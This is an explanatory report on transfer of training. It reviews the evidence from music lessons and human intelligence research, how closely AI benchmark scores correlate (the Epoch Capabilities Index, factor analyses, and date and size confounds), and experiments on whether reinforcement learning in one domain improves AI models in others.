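Sala and Gobet found that music training had little effect in randomised studies with passive controls, after removing five unusual data points. But when Bigand and Tillmann ran the same program, it flagged nine. With all nine removed, the results of randomised and non-randomised studies no longer differed significantly.

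The other was that some control groups had an unfair advantage. In several studies, the control children practised recognising the sounds in words and were then tested on exactly that. The test measured near transfer for them, whereas it measured far transfer for the children who learned music, so a difference of zero would mean that music had helped as much as direct practice. Bigand and Tillmann removed 21 such comparisons, then removed studies that had not tested the children beforehand and a few more outliers. The average effect was then 0.234 (95% confidence interval 0.14 to 0.33), or about 3.5 IQ points.

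The criticism of the control groups is sound, but the figure of 0.234 doesn't show that the benefit survives a fair comparison. It averages studies with active controls and studies with passive ones, so it includes any placebo effect in the passive-control studies. Bigand and Tillmann point out that the type of control made no significant difference in their final analysis, but with so few studies, a real difference could easily fail to reach significance. They conclude only that a causal interpretation cannot be rejected, and they call for new trials with fair control groups.

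*Please don't stop the music* (Román-Caballero, Vadillo and colleagues, 2022) found a similar effect, 0.26, for children learning an instrument. According to *Cognitive enrichment through art*, which describes a trial of music and visual arts lessons, the gains were in skills such as literacy and short-term memory, but not in general intelligence or mathematics. If that is right, music lessons may improve several skills without raising general ability.

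Gobet and Sala restated their null result in 2022 in *Cognitive Training* but did not respond to the reanalysis. Schellenberg and Lima (2023), in *Music Training and Nonmusical Abilities*, considered both sides and judged the evidence that music lessons cause other benefits to be "weak or nonexistent", though they accept that a small effect is possible. The dispute is therefore over whether music lessons have no effect on IQ or raise it by a few points, which would not be enough to make a music student good at an unrelated profession such as law.

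Years of schooling have a clearer effect. Ritchie and Tucker-Drob (2018) combined studies of more than 600,000 people, some of which compared pupils before and after governments raised the school-leaving age. An extra year of education raised IQ scores by about one to five points. However, an IQ score combines several tests, so a pupil could raise it by improving on only a few of them. Ritchie, Bates and Deary (2015) examined about 1,100 Scots who had taken an intelligence test at 11 and a range of tests at 70. The results best fit the idea that education had improved particular skills, not the general ability behind them all.

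These findings are weaker evidence about machines than about people. Thirty hours of chess lessons are a small part of a child's experience, whereas a developer can make chess, or anything else, a large part of a model's training. Comparing two copies of a model also rules out self-selection and excitement about the lessons as explanations for any difference.

### Why people who do well on one test tend to do well on others

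Some abilities predict how well people perform in real life, but practising those abilities has mostly failed to improve that performance. Many training programmes assume that it will because the abilities are predictive, an inference that *Testing the Effects of 3D Multiple Object Tracking Training* spells out. Explaining the failure requires asking why the abilities correlate.

In 1901 it was not obvious that people's abilities correlate. Thorndike and Woodworth cited a study by Clark Wissler, who had found almost no correlation between different mental tests among Columbia University students. But his tests were short and unreliable, and the students all attended the same selective university, so their abilities varied little. Unreliable measurement and a narrow range of ability both lower correlations, as they do in studies of doctors. In 1904 the British psychologist Charles Spearman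 allowed for unreliable measurement and found that children who did well in one school subject tended to do well in the others.

Psychologists have since found the same pattern in hundreds of datasets. People with large vocabularies tend to be better than average at arithmetic, remembering lists and rotating shapes in their heads. Scores on different ability tests all correlate positively across a population, a pattern called the positive manifold. A single general factor, called *g*, typically accounts for 40% to 50% of the variation in scores on a diverse set of tests.

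Spearman thought that *g* reflected a common cause, something like a supply of mental energy that every task draws on. Modern candidates include genes, health and the efficiency of the brain. If *g* has a correlation of 0.8 with an arithmetic test and 0.7 with a vocabulary test, and nothing else connects the two tests, they will have a correlation of 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56 with each other. On this view, training fails to raise general ability because practice at arithmetic improves arithmetic without changing the common cause. In the example of the invented companies that sold chess and contract software, the common cause was spending.

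But the same correlations can arise without any single cause. Spearman's critic Godfrey Thomson showed in 1916 that overlapping processes would be enough. Suppose the mind has 100 independent processes, of which the arithmetic test uses 64 and the vocabulary test 49, picked at random. On average the tests will share 31.4 of them (64 × 49 / 100), and their expected correlation will be about

31.4 / √(64 × 49) = 0.56

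This is the same as before, although the model contains many small abilities and no general one. Test scores alone therefore cannot show which account is right.

Kovacs and Conway (2016) proposed a more specific version, in which the shared processes are mainly those that control attention and working memory. Their theory fits the manifold well but makes the training results harder to explain, because enlarging working memory should help with every task that depends on it. The training may not enlarge it, however. *Cognitive Training* describes a study in which researchers taught people to use mental images in the n-back task. The participants got better at some new versions of that task but not at working-memory tasks with a different structure, apparently because they had learned a trick specific to the n-back task.

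Van der Maas and colleagues (2006) suggested a third possibility, called mutualism, in which abilities start out independent but help each other grow. A child with a good vocabulary understands more explanations and so reasons better, and a child who reasons well can work out the meanings of more words. Kievit and colleagues (2017) found some support for this in 785 people aged 14 to 25. Those who started with better vocabularies improved more in reasoning over the next year or so, and those who started with better reasoning improved more in vocabulary. The study was observational, however, so something else may have caused both patterns.

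Mutualism requires transfer, but it can be compatible with the trials because the amount can be very small. If ten otherwise independent abilities each rise by 0.07 points for every one-point rise in any of the others, any two of them will have a correlation of about 0.42 once growth has settled down. A training programme that raises one ability by half a standard deviation, roughly what working-memory training does for memory tasks, will raise each of the others by only 0.035 standard deviations at first, and by about 0.08 after all the indirect effects. The trials could easily miss an effect of that size. For working-memory training with active controls, the 95% confidence interval in Sala and Gobet runs from −0.05 to 0.15.

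The three accounts imply different ways to raise ability. If there is a common cause, anything that improves it, such as better childhood nutrition, should help with everything. If abilities overlap, training should help wherever it improves a process that other tasks share. Mutualism suggests starting early and continuing for years, which is closer to schooling than to a few weeks of computer exercises. Most of the evidence is compatible with some mixture of the three.

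### Selection into chess and music

The positive manifold helps explain why chess and music seemed promising ways to train the mind. Sala and Gobet report that chess players score about half a standard deviation higher than non-players on cognitive tests, and that stronger players score higher than weaker ones. Cleverer people may take up chess, do well at it and therefore keep playing. That explanation is at least as likely as chess making people cleverer, but an observer could easily conclude that chess was the cause.

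Selection need not be extreme to produce a difference this large. People in the top half of the population average 0.8 standard deviations above the mean, and people in the bottom half average 0.8 below it. If people in the top half were four times as likely to take up chess and stay with it, players would average (4 × 0.8 − 1 × 0.8) / 5 = 0.48 standard deviations above the mean, even if playing chess had no effect.

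Music provides more direct evidence because researchers have followed children over time. Schellenberg and Lima describe a study of pupils aged about 11 to 13, half of whom opted for three extra hours of music a week. The music group had higher cognitive ability at the start, and the gap was the same after a year of lessons. Children who take lessons for longer also tend to have better-educated parents and to be more open to new experiences.

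If music lessons raised general ability, professional musicians should show the largest benefit because they have the most training. Schellenberg and Lima report that amateurs with musical training outscore untrained people on cognitive tests, but professionals do not. Selection could produce this pattern if trained amateurs often come from ambitious families and go on to other careers, while professionals are people with a particular gift for music.

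### Prediction without transfer

A test score can therefore help predict performance elsewhere even if practicing for the test would not improve that performance. A vocabulary test can help an employer choose mechanics because people with large vocabularies also tend to learn other things quickly, not because vocabulary helps them repair engines. Coaching applicants for the test would raise their scores without making them better mechanics, so the scores would become less useful for choosing among them.

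Psychologists have measured how strong such predictions are most thoroughly for jobs. For many years the standard figure was a correlation of 0.51 between general ability tests and job performance, from a 1998 review by Schmidt and Hunter. The correlations in the original studies were much lower. Researchers had raised them because supervisors' ratings are an unreliable measure of performance, and because employers only see how the people they hire perform, whose scores may cover a narrower range than all applicants' scores.

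Sackett and colleagues argued in 2022 that the allowance for hiring had been far too large. Most of the studies tested people who already had the job, and their employers had usually not chosen them by the test or anything closely related to it, so hiring would have narrowed the range of scores only slightly and there was little to correct. Their revised estimate was 0.31. In 2024, Sackett and another group of colleagues left out the older studies, many of which were more than fifty years old, and combined 113 studies from this century. Their estimate was 0.22.

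The revision is still disputed. Critics including Oh, Le and Roth (2023) argue that Sackett and his colleagues corrected too little. The newest figure may also differ from older ones because jobs have changed. For most practical purposes, 0.2 to 0.3 is a reasonable current estimate, and 0.5 is probably too high.

The difference matters more for groups than for individuals, because none of these correlations is high enough to judge one person confidently. If test scores and job performance both follow a bell curve, someone in the top half on the test has a 67% chance of being in the top half at work when the correlation is 0.51, a 60% chance when it is 0.31, and a 57% chance when it is 0.22. With no correlation, the chance would be 50%. An employer who hires hundreds of people can still gain a good deal from a 57% chance, because the errors average out.

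A regulator assessing a single model has no such advantage, much like an employer with one applicant. But the human figures can't be used to estimate how large the error would be. Job ratings are noisy, people in the same job tend to have similar abilities, and motivation and health affect their work. AI models vary much more in ability, and evaluators can test each one on thousands of tasks, so the correlations between domains could be far higher for AI.

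## How closely do AI scores in different domains rise together?

AI models that do well on one benchmark usually do well on others, and the pattern is stronger than it is among people taking different ability tests. But much of it comes from comparing models of very different ages and sizes. It is less clear how far the pattern holds among models released at about the same time.

### How a general score is built

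Few models have been tested on the same benchmarks. Old models have usually not been run on the newest tests, and developers seldom run a new model on tests that it would almost certainly ace. Averaging each model's available scores would therefore favour models that were given easy tests.

Schools have the same problem when pupils sit different exams. Item response theory, a statistical model that estimates the ability of test takers and the difficulty of test items on one scale, offers a solution. In a common version, the formula is

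P = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

- P is the probability that the test taker answers the item correctly.
- θ (theta) is the test taker's ability.
- b is the item's difficulty.
- a is the item's slope, which sets how quickly success rises with ability.
- exp is the exponential function.

When ability equals difficulty, P is 50%. As ability increases, P follows an S-shaped curve from near 0% to near 100%.

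The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a general score from the research organisation Epoch AI, applies this formula to whole benchmarks instead of single questions. In Epoch AI's *Methodology*, P is a model's expected score on a benchmark, θ is the model's general capability, b is the benchmark's difficulty, and a is its slope. Two benchmarks can be equally difficult but have different slopes. A model needs about 35 more ECI points to go from 20% to 80% on WeirdML, which has a slope of 0.08, but only about 13 on ARC-AGI, which has a slope of 0.21.

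Models that have taken several benchmarks make it possible to compare models that have taken entirely different ones. Suppose two benchmarks both have a slope of 0.1. Model X takes only the easy one, Model Y takes only the hard one, and both score 50%, so each model's ability equals the difficulty of the benchmark it took. Model Z takes both and scores 73% on the easy one and 27% on the hard one. By the formula, Z's ability is 10 points above the easy benchmark's difficulty and 10 points below the hard one's. The hard benchmark is therefore 20 points harder, and Y is 20 points more capable than X.

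This reasoning assumes that Z is equally good at both kinds of task. If Z's developer had trained it specially for the easy benchmark, the gap between the benchmarks would look too large and Y would be rated too highly. Such errors tend to average out when many models link the benchmarks, unless most of those models have the same bias.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) developed the method in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, using 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. About four-fifths of the possible scores were missing. A program searches for the abilities, difficulties and slopes that best reproduce the known scores. The units are arbitrary, because adding the same number to every ability and difficulty would leave all the predictions unchanged. Epoch AI therefore sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

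Ho and colleagues acknowledge that no single number can fully describe a model, and say they chose one for simplicity. Their formula still fits fairly well, accounting for an average of 81% of the variation on benchmarks with more than 40 scores. The calculation does not use release dates, so the index's steady rise over time is not built into it.

### How strong the correlations are

Epoch AI also compared 15 benchmarks two at a time, with at least five models in common for each pair. It used rank correlations, which depend only on the order in which each benchmark places the models. The median correlation was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as two maths tests, and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories, such as maths and coding. At those values, predicting a model's rank on one benchmark from its rank on another would produce smaller errors than always guessing the middle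 rank. The errors would be 61% as large for benchmarks in the same category and 73% as large for benchmarks in different categories.

Prediction is therefore only slightly worse across categories than within one. However, the named categories were maths, coding and reasoning, which are closely related, so the figure of 0.68 is weak evidence about domains as far apart as computer security and commodity trading.

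Principal component analysis summarises many correlations at once. It finds the weighted sum of benchmark scores that accounts for as much of the variation among models as possible, then a second sum, uncorrelated with the first, that accounts for as much of the remaining variation as possible, and so on. In Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, the first component accounted for about half the variation in the data behind the ECI. Its weights were all positive, so a model with a high value on this component tended to score well on most benchmarks.

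Other datasets give a larger share than Epoch AI's. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found that one factor accounted for 75% of the variation among 156 models on ten benchmarks. In *One Capability or Many?*, Zhu (2026) found that the first component accounted for 79% of the variation on twelve benchmarks. Epoch AI's figure may be lower because its benchmarks were more varied and many scores were missing.

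A large first principal component adds little information beyond the correlations themselves. If every pair among k benchmarks has the same correlation r, the first component's share of the variation is (1 + (k − 1)r) / k. The average correlation among Zhu's twelve benchmarks was 0.79, so the formula gives a share of 81%, close to the actual 79%.

The second component in Epoch AI's data was only slightly larger than random numbers would have produced. It had positive weights on tests in which a model carries out long tasks with software, and negative weights on tests of vision and very hard maths. Epoch AI called it "Claudiness" because the five models with the highest values were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, while the five with the lowest were all from OpenAI.

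Other evidence supports this component, though it is weak enough that it could be due to chance. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better than the ECI predicted on a coding benchmark, and that several did worse than predicted on one that used images. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) found that the strength in software had lasted through most generations of Claude. The weakness in maths may be fading, since the maths scores of Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 were within one point of their general scores.

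These comparisons use a separate index for each domain. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* keeps each benchmark's difficulty and slope from the general index but re-estimates a model's capability from one domain's benchmarks alone. A model with a maths index of 160 and a general index of 155 is as good at maths as expected for a model with a general index of 160. The domain indices cannot show whether models across the industry have improved equally fast at maths and software, because the method scales every index to rise at the same pace as the general index.

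### Why early studies found different numbers of factors

Factor analysis is closely related to principal component analysis. It models the correlations among tests using a few hidden variables, called factors, and sets aside variation specific to one test. Two early studies of language models used it and came to different conclusions.

*Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (Burnell, Hao and colleagues, 2023) examined 29 models on 27 tasks. The average correlation between tasks was 0.56. Three factors accounted for 82% of the variation, and the researchers interpreted them as comprehension, language modelling and reasoning. The statistical fit was poor because there were so few models, though a second method produced much the same grouping.

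Ilić and Gignac (2023), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, studied 591 models on 12 tests. The average correlation between test scores was 0.73, compared with 0.45 to 0.50 for people, and a general factor accounted for 66% of the variation. They expected four narrower factors as well but found only one, which combined knowledge and reading.

The choice of tests explains part of the difference. Burnell and colleagues included tasks that directly measured how well a model predicts the next fragment of text. Instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests, correlated at −0.50 with ability at those tasks and at 0.44 with reasoning, so the two abilities were bound to look distinct. Ilić and Gignac used no such tasks and took most of their tests from MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam. Their three composite tests of knowledge, which ranged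 from law and ethics to health, correlated with one another at 0.98 or 0.99.

Researchers also use different rules for deciding how many factors to keep. Zhu cites a 2026 study that used less strict criteria and found eight factors in the scores of 60 models on 44 benchmarks. Finding three factors does not necessarily rule out a general factor. Burnell and colleagues' factors were positively correlated, at 0.22 to 0.51, so a general factor could account for some of that correlation. As with *g* in people, this kind of analysis describes the correlations without showing what causes them.

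Long AI tests are also unusually reliable, which can raise the correlations between their scores and complicate the comparison with people. Among the six tests with 52 questions or fewer, the average correlation in Ilić and Gignac's data was 0.63, still higher than for people. The tests were also less varied than a full human intelligence test, and none measured spatial ability.

### What inflates the correlations

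Suppose that companies release two models a year for three years, and that each model takes a maths test and a law test.

| Year | Model | Maths | Law |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 20 | 30 |
| 1 | B | 30 | 20 |
| 2 | C | 50 | 60 |
| 2 | D | 60 | 50 |
| 3 | E | 80 | 90 |
| 3 | F | 90 | 80 |

The correlation between maths and law scores is 0.92 across all six models but −1 within each year. The average score on both tests rises from 25 to 55 to 85 over the three years, and this shared rise is much larger than the difference between the two models released each year. The model with the higher maths score is therefore also better at law when two models come from different years, but worse when they come from the same year.

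Epoch AI warns that the spread of model release dates also affects the correlations in its own figures. One benchmark in its data, from the evaluation organisation METR, covers models from GPT-2 XL in 2019 to Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025. Almost any test would put those two in the same order, so a wide range of dates produces high correlations. Another benchmark covers only models released since December 2024, so its rankings can more easily differ from those of other tests.

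Model size can have the same effect. In *BenchScope*, Sha and Zhao (2026) compared scores on MATH, a set of maths problems, and MuSR, a test of reasoning. The correlation was about 0.5 across 4,576 open models (ones anyone can download), but −0.64 in a selected group of 188 of them. Sha and Zhao attribute this reversal, an example of Simpson's paradox, to differences in model size.

The negative figure may not hold for other groups, and many pairs of benchmarks show no such reversal. For example, the correlation between two broader tests, BBH and MMLU-Pro, was 0.96 overall and between 0.88 and 0.97 in all seven groups that Sha and Zhao checked.

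Many open models are also closely related. Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI Cartography* that many entries on a popular leaderboard are modified or merged versions of a few original models. A hundred near-copies of two originals provide little more information than the originals do. If one original is better at both maths and law, the correlation between maths and law scores across the copies will be close to 1. If each original is better at one subject, it will be close to −1. Neither correlation would be a reliable guide to the next model's scores.

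Even unrelated developers may use similar training data. If they all mix subjects in similar proportions, a developer that spends more on training will tend to improve in every subject at once. Developers can also train for well-known benchmarks, and Epoch AI notes some evidence that makers of open models do this more aggressively than other developers. A company that prepared for twenty benchmarks could raise all twenty scores without improving as much on other tasks.

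Missing scores make these problems harder to detect. Only a few models may have scores on both benchmarks in a pair, and evaluators do not choose those models at random. Epoch AI estimated each missing score in its component analysis from the five most similar models. This method is reasonable, but it assumes that models with similar scores on some benchmarks will have similar scores on others, which the analysis is partly meant to test.

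However, newer and larger models really are better at many things, so subtracting the effect of date also removes real progress. Whether to subtract it depends on which models someone wants to compare.

### What remains after allowing for date and size

Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, examined 4,395 open models on 19 tasks, mostly tests of reasoning. The average rank correlation between tasks was 0.64. It fell to 0.48, about the level found among people, after Kearns subtracted the performance that each model's size predicted. The correlations for a few pairs of tasks became slightly negative, but most of the positive correlation remained.

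Kearns argues that the general factor is largely a stand-in for model size. A standard analysis produced one dominant factor with 72% of the shared variation. An analysis that included size produced three main factors with 41%, 36% and 14%, but it also transformed the scores to allow for the S-shaped curve. With the transformation alone, the shares were 41%, 37% and 14%, so the transformation explains nearly all of the change and size very little.

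Zhu tested whether release date has a similar influence, using results up to July 2026. The main analysis covered 96 entries with scores on all twelve benchmarks, although some were the same model with different reasoning settings. Release date accounted for about half the variation in the leading factor. After Zhu subtracted the effect of date, that factor's share of the common variation fell from 74.5% to 59.6%. The 95% confidence interval for the drop ran from −5 to 33 percentage points, so there may have been no drop. Using a standard test, Zhu still found evidence for only one factor.

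Zhu also predicted models' scores on each of four benchmarks of professional work and software use from their results on the other eleven benchmarks. Release date and size alone accounted for 46% of the variation, while the average of the other scores accounted for 77%. A general score therefore contains information beyond a model's release date and size. Using three factors raised the figure to 81%, but this advantage disappeared with some prediction methods. The eleven predictors included the other three professional benchmarks, so the result does not show how well academic tests alone would predict these scores.

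Hardy and colleagues compared six possible structures for the scores of more than 4,000 open models and favoured one with a general factor and a separate factor for each benchmark. A structure with no general factor predicted withheld answers almost as well, but was worse at reproducing the correlations among questions. Larger models did better overall, but for some benchmarks, scores on the benchmark-specific factor fell as model size increased.

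Sha and Zhao measured effective dimensionality, which would be 1 if a single component accounted for all the variation in scores and 6 if six uncorrelated components contributed equally. It was 1.7 for the six benchmarks on the leaderboard, and between 1.5 and 2.2 in the seven smaller groups of models. Even this modest extra variation can matter a great deal for a particular model, as the one with the best average score ranked only 441st in maths.

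The same measure suggests that a new subject matters less than a new kind of task. MMLU-Pro is a single exam with questions in 14 subjects, from biology to economics, and its effective dimensionality by subject was only 1.1. By contrast, the correlation between MuSR and IFEval, which tests whether models follow precise instructions, was only 0.32. For the regulator, a general score is therefore a better guide to how well GPT-6.2 Astra would answer exam questions about commodity markets than to how well it would trade in them.

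The number of dimensions also depends on who takes the tests. One project in 2026 added people to the ECI, from average adults to committees of experts. Most people score almost perfectly on abstract visual puzzles but near chance on graduate-level science questions, whereas many models show the opposite pattern. No single scale can fit both patterns, so the researchers used four: abstract reasoning, scientific knowledge, long tasks with software, and older question-and-answer tests. Four scales also predicted withheld scores better than one did.

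Only 6% of the possible scores were available, too few to determine the four scales without added assumptions. The researchers assumed, for example, that experts are at least as good as generalists at everything and that new versions of a model usually improve on old ones. Even then, four of the ten runs placed the human groups differently, mainly on long tasks. The exact positions are therefore uncertain, but the original observation about puzzles and science questions does not depend on the statistics. One general scale may describe today's models fairly well because their developers train them in similar ways, but it may not describe a mind with a different history.

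### Comparing old models with new ones, and current models with each other

The correlations support fairly confident predictions about models from different generations. Suppose that a model's strength in any one domain differs from its general score by a random amount, with a standard deviation of 5 ECI points. If two models are 20 points apart, as Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 are, the one with the higher general score has a 99.8% chance of being better in a domain picked at random. If they are only 2 points apart, the chance is 61%. (The difference between two such random amounts has a standard deviation of 5 × √2, or about 7.1 points.)

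The figure of 5 points is invented, but leading models often have very similar general scores. When Ho and colleagues fitted their index, the ten best models were within about 0.2 units of one another on its original scale. The best available model was improving by about 0.55 units a year, so that gap represents roughly four months of progress. When general scores are that close, each model's particular strengths will often determine which is better in a given domain.

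Choosing models for their similar general scores also changes the correlation. If two models have the same average on two tests and one does better on the first, it must do worse on the second. This is why the correlation within each year of the invented example was −1. Among all the models released in a given year, the correlation is probably positive, since companies sell small, cheap models alongside their best ones. Among the few best models, it could be close to zero or negative, and there are too few of them to measure it precisely.

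Zhu therefore advises buyers choosing between current models to compare those released at about the same time, and to look at separate benchmarks as well as the overall index. Separate benchmarks can rank the same models differently. In SecureBio's results for OpenAI's two Astra models, the one that was better in virology was worse in molecular biology.

For the regulator, a large lead on the ECI would be good evidence that GPT-6.2 Astra knows more about commodity markets than a model from two years earlier, but much weaker evidence that it knows more than a rival released in the same month. The correlations concern only which model is better, not whether either could manipulate a market.

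## Does training a model in one domain make it better in others?

Greg Burnham of Epoch AI has proposed two explanations for the single dimension that dominates benchmark scores. In the "deep" world, one underlying ability determines how well a model does at seemingly unrelated tasks, so raising that ability improves the model at everything. In the "contingent" world, models have many separate abilities, and each takes separate work to improve. Scores still rise together because customers want models that can do many things, so developers work on all those abilities.

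Training in one domain has sometimes made AI systems better in others and sometimes not. AlphaGo played the board game Go better than any human but could do nothing else. Early language models learned only to predict text from the web, yet they beat specialised systems at many language tasks.

Maths and law scores would rise together whether a developer improved one general ability or paid for better training in each subject, so benchmark tables would look much the same in both cases. Burnham treats Claude's unusual profile as slight evidence for the second case, the contingent world, because Anthropic concentrated on coding and its models were not exceptional at advanced maths. He also suggests testing models on something unusual, but outsiders can't tell what would be unusual for a model because they don't know what its training data contained.

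Researchers can avoid this problem by training a copy of a model on maths alone and then testing it on law. Its law score should rise in the deep world and stay the same in the contingent one. Real models could fall anywhere between these two results.

### Training on maths alone

Several groups ran experiments of this kind on open models in 2025 and 2026, using either reinforcement learning or supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to reproduce worked answers, often written by a stronger model. The main studies all used a form of reinforcement learning called GRPO, in which the model attempts each problem several times and the algorithm compares the attempts:

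advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group

If two of eight answers are right and earn a reward of 1, and the rest earn 0, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each right answer then has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58, so training makes answers like the right ones more likely. If all eight are wrong, their rewards are equal and the model learns nothing from the problem.

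In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) compared the two methods on the same set of about 47,000 maths examples. They trained one copy of Qwen3-14B-Base, an open model with 14 billion parameters, on a larger model's worked answers and another by reinforcement learning. The table gives the models' scores in per cent.

| Test | Before training | After worked answers | After reinforcement learning |
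|---|---|---|---|
| Maths (average of four tests) | 27.7 | 49.8 | 53.8 |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | 42.6 | 55.9 | 57.7 |
| Programming (LiveCodeBench) | 29.7 | 21.9 | 40.6 |
| Healthcare exams (HeadQA) | 37.6 | 34.8 | 40.2 |
| Planning (ACPBench) | 10.7 | 68.6 | 65.4 |
| Common sense about time (MC-TACO) | 67.7 | 38.2 | 74.0 |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 69.2 | 42.3 | 70.0 |
| Questions in a conversation (CoQA) | 10.0 | 1.7 | 28.2 |
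| Spotting false statements (HaluEval) | 35.7 | 2.3 | 40.7 |

Reinforcement learning and learning from worked answers both raised the maths average by more than 20 points. Reinforcement learning also raised the other eight scores, though by less than three points on the healthcare exams, which require facts that maths problems don't contain. Learning from worked answers lowered six of those eight scores. Huan and colleagues saw a similar contrast when they tested more than 20 existing models.

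The paper's summary measure of transfer is less reliable than the raw scores. It averages each test's percentage gain over its starting score, so the sixfold rise in planning dominates the average. Excluding planning, the average gain on the other reasoning tests is about 26% for training with reinforcement learning and roughly zero for training on worked answers.

Hu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking Barriers*, got less encouraging results from reinforcement learning. They trained copies of a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 40,000 problems each, in maths, code, or other subjects that require a lot of knowledge. Maths training raised maths scores by 3.1 points and lowered the average on everything else by 1.8. It did help with code, but not with questions about law, finance and medicine. Maths and code have a lot in common. So do coding and computer security, and reports attribute Claude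 Mythos Preview's security skill partly to its training in coding.

The two studies started with different kinds of model. Huan and colleagues used one that had not yet learned to reason at length, while Hu and colleagues used one that had already learned to do so from another model's worked answers. If maths training mainly teaches a transferable habit of working step by step and checking the result, a model that already has the habit would gain little in other domains. Hu and colleagues also found that the gap between gains in maths and gains elsewhere widened as training went on, which fits this explanation. But the models differed greatly in size too, so the explanation remains a guess.

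In a further experiment with a different model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, maths training raised maths scores by 6.5 points and other scores by 1.4. Hu and colleagues stress that the gap between the two was again about five points. But the change in other scores from a loss to a gain matters more than the gap in judging whether maths training helps elsewhere.

They also compared 18 existing models with the models they were trained from. On average, scores rose by 2.9 points in the trained domains and fell by 3.2 in other domains, though the changes in other domains ranged from −28 to +24. Some of the scores are hard to interpret. One model trained on finance fell from 3.3% to 1.3% on PubMedQA, a medical test whose only answers are yes, no and maybe. Guessing would score far higher than that, so both versions were probably failing to give answers the grading program could read.

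### Which domains gain

In *When Domains Interact*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained copies of Qwen3-4B-Base, each on 5,000 problems from one of four domains. The logic problems all involved characters who either always lie or always tell the truth. The puzzles were more varied. The table shows the gains in percentage points.

| Trained on | Maths | Science | Logic | Puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
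| Maths | 25.7 | 9.0 | 9.0 | 3.8 |
| Science | 20.8 | 27.3 | 3.6 | 2.3 |
| Logic | 24.2 | 13.4 | 76.6 | 3.4 |
| Puzzles | 18.2 | 18.5 | 12.8 | 26.7 |

Logic training improved maths scores almost as much as maths training did, but maths training raised logic scores by only 9 points, compared with 77 for logic training. This is difficult to explain if a single ability drove all the scores, because the two trained copies made similar gains in maths and so should have made similar gains in logic.

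Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, found a similar pattern across six domains in models with 7 billion and 32 billion parameters. Maths, code and science scores rose after training in other domains. Scores for logic, predicting a program's output, and answering questions about tables improved substantially only after training in that same domain. In maths and code, training in other domains raised scores more on easier tests than on harder ones.

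Both groups suspect that pretraining explains the difference. The models had probably read a lot of maths and few logic puzzles during pretraining, so almost any practice at reasoning could bring out their maths ability, but they still had to learn to solve the puzzles.

### New skill or better use of old skill

Some of the evidence for this explanation comes from research, cited by Cheng and colleagues, in which models improved at maths even when the rewards were random or deliberately wrong. The effect was strong in Qwen models, which most of these experiments used, and much weaker in other models. If random rewards can raise a Qwen model's maths score, a rise after logic training is not good evidence that the training taught it any maths. Trials of brain training had the same problem until researchers gave the control group an activity too. A copy of the model trained with random rewards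 would be a similar control.

Cheng and colleagues also gave models many attempts at each problem and counted a success if any attempt was right. On a hard maths test, the original 7-billion-parameter model caught up with the trained one at 64 attempts. Training had made the model more likely to find solutions it could already reach. On logic-grid puzzles the trained model stayed ahead, which suggests it had learned something new. The larger trained model stayed ahead of its original version on both.

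A low starting score may also have little to do with reasoning. In Yang and colleagues' experiment, the untrained model scored about 10% on the multiple-choice science test, where guessing would yield 25%. Maths training raised the score to 19.6%, still worse than guessing. Much of that gain could have come from learning to finish an answer and present it properly.

Li, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Can One Domain Help Others?*, found clearer signs of the same problem. When they trained a 7-billion-parameter model on maths problems, its score on one programming test rose from 70% to 82%, while its score on another fell from 65% to 39%. A change in programming ability alone probably wouldn't move two scores so far in opposite directions. Scores also fell sharply when the wording around the questions differed between training and testing.

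Experiments can reduce this problem by using a test on which the model already presents its answers correctly. *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (2026) used such a test for a model trained to find counterexamples to mathematical statements. Reinforcement learning raised the model's score on a school maths test from 83% to 88%, while imitation alone left it at 82%. The transfer looks real, but it is modest and stays within maths.

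Models may also pick up more general habits. *Learning Generative Selection for Best-of-N* (2026) describes training models to choose the best of several proposed answers. Training on maths answers made them better at choosing between programs, but training on programs helped little with maths. Comparing candidates and looking for errors is useful in both fields. The feedback was more reliable in maths, because a faulty program can still pass a limited set of tests.

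These results resemble Gick and Holyoak's experiment with the tumour puzzle, in which many people could use the fortress story once someone told them it was relevant. Reinforcement learning in another domain may act partly like that hint. Whether training reveals an ability or creates one matters for predicting transfer, because a hint can only help where the model already has the knowledge. The difference may not matter much to a safety tester, since the model becomes more capable either way.

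### Forgetting

Training in one domain can also damage performance in another. Li and colleagues trained a model on an arithmetic game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. Its score on the game rose from 1% to 77%, but its average on two programming tests fell from 67% to 30%. A version that had already learned to follow instructions lost only about two points in programming after the same training. The training may therefore have disrupted how the first version responded to requests more than its knowledge of code.

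Reinforcement learning usually changes a model less than training it to imitate worked answers, because reinforcement learning selects among the model's own answers. Imitation pushes the model towards text that it might never have written. Huan and colleagues compared each trained model's choice of words with the original model's. When they asked for a resignation email, reinforcement learning had changed the ranking of 14 word fragments, and imitation had changed 158. The 158 included many words such as "Wait" and "Alternatively", which are useful in a long calculation but not in an email.

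The order of training matters too. Yang and colleagues trained a model on science, and its score on the science test fell from 38.3% to 25.4% after further training on maths. A model trained on maths first and then science scored 40.8% on the same test. Training on maths, science and logic together avoided most of this loss. The resulting model scored 80% on maths, 40% on science and 95% on logic, compared with 83%, 38% and 88% for models trained on one subject each.

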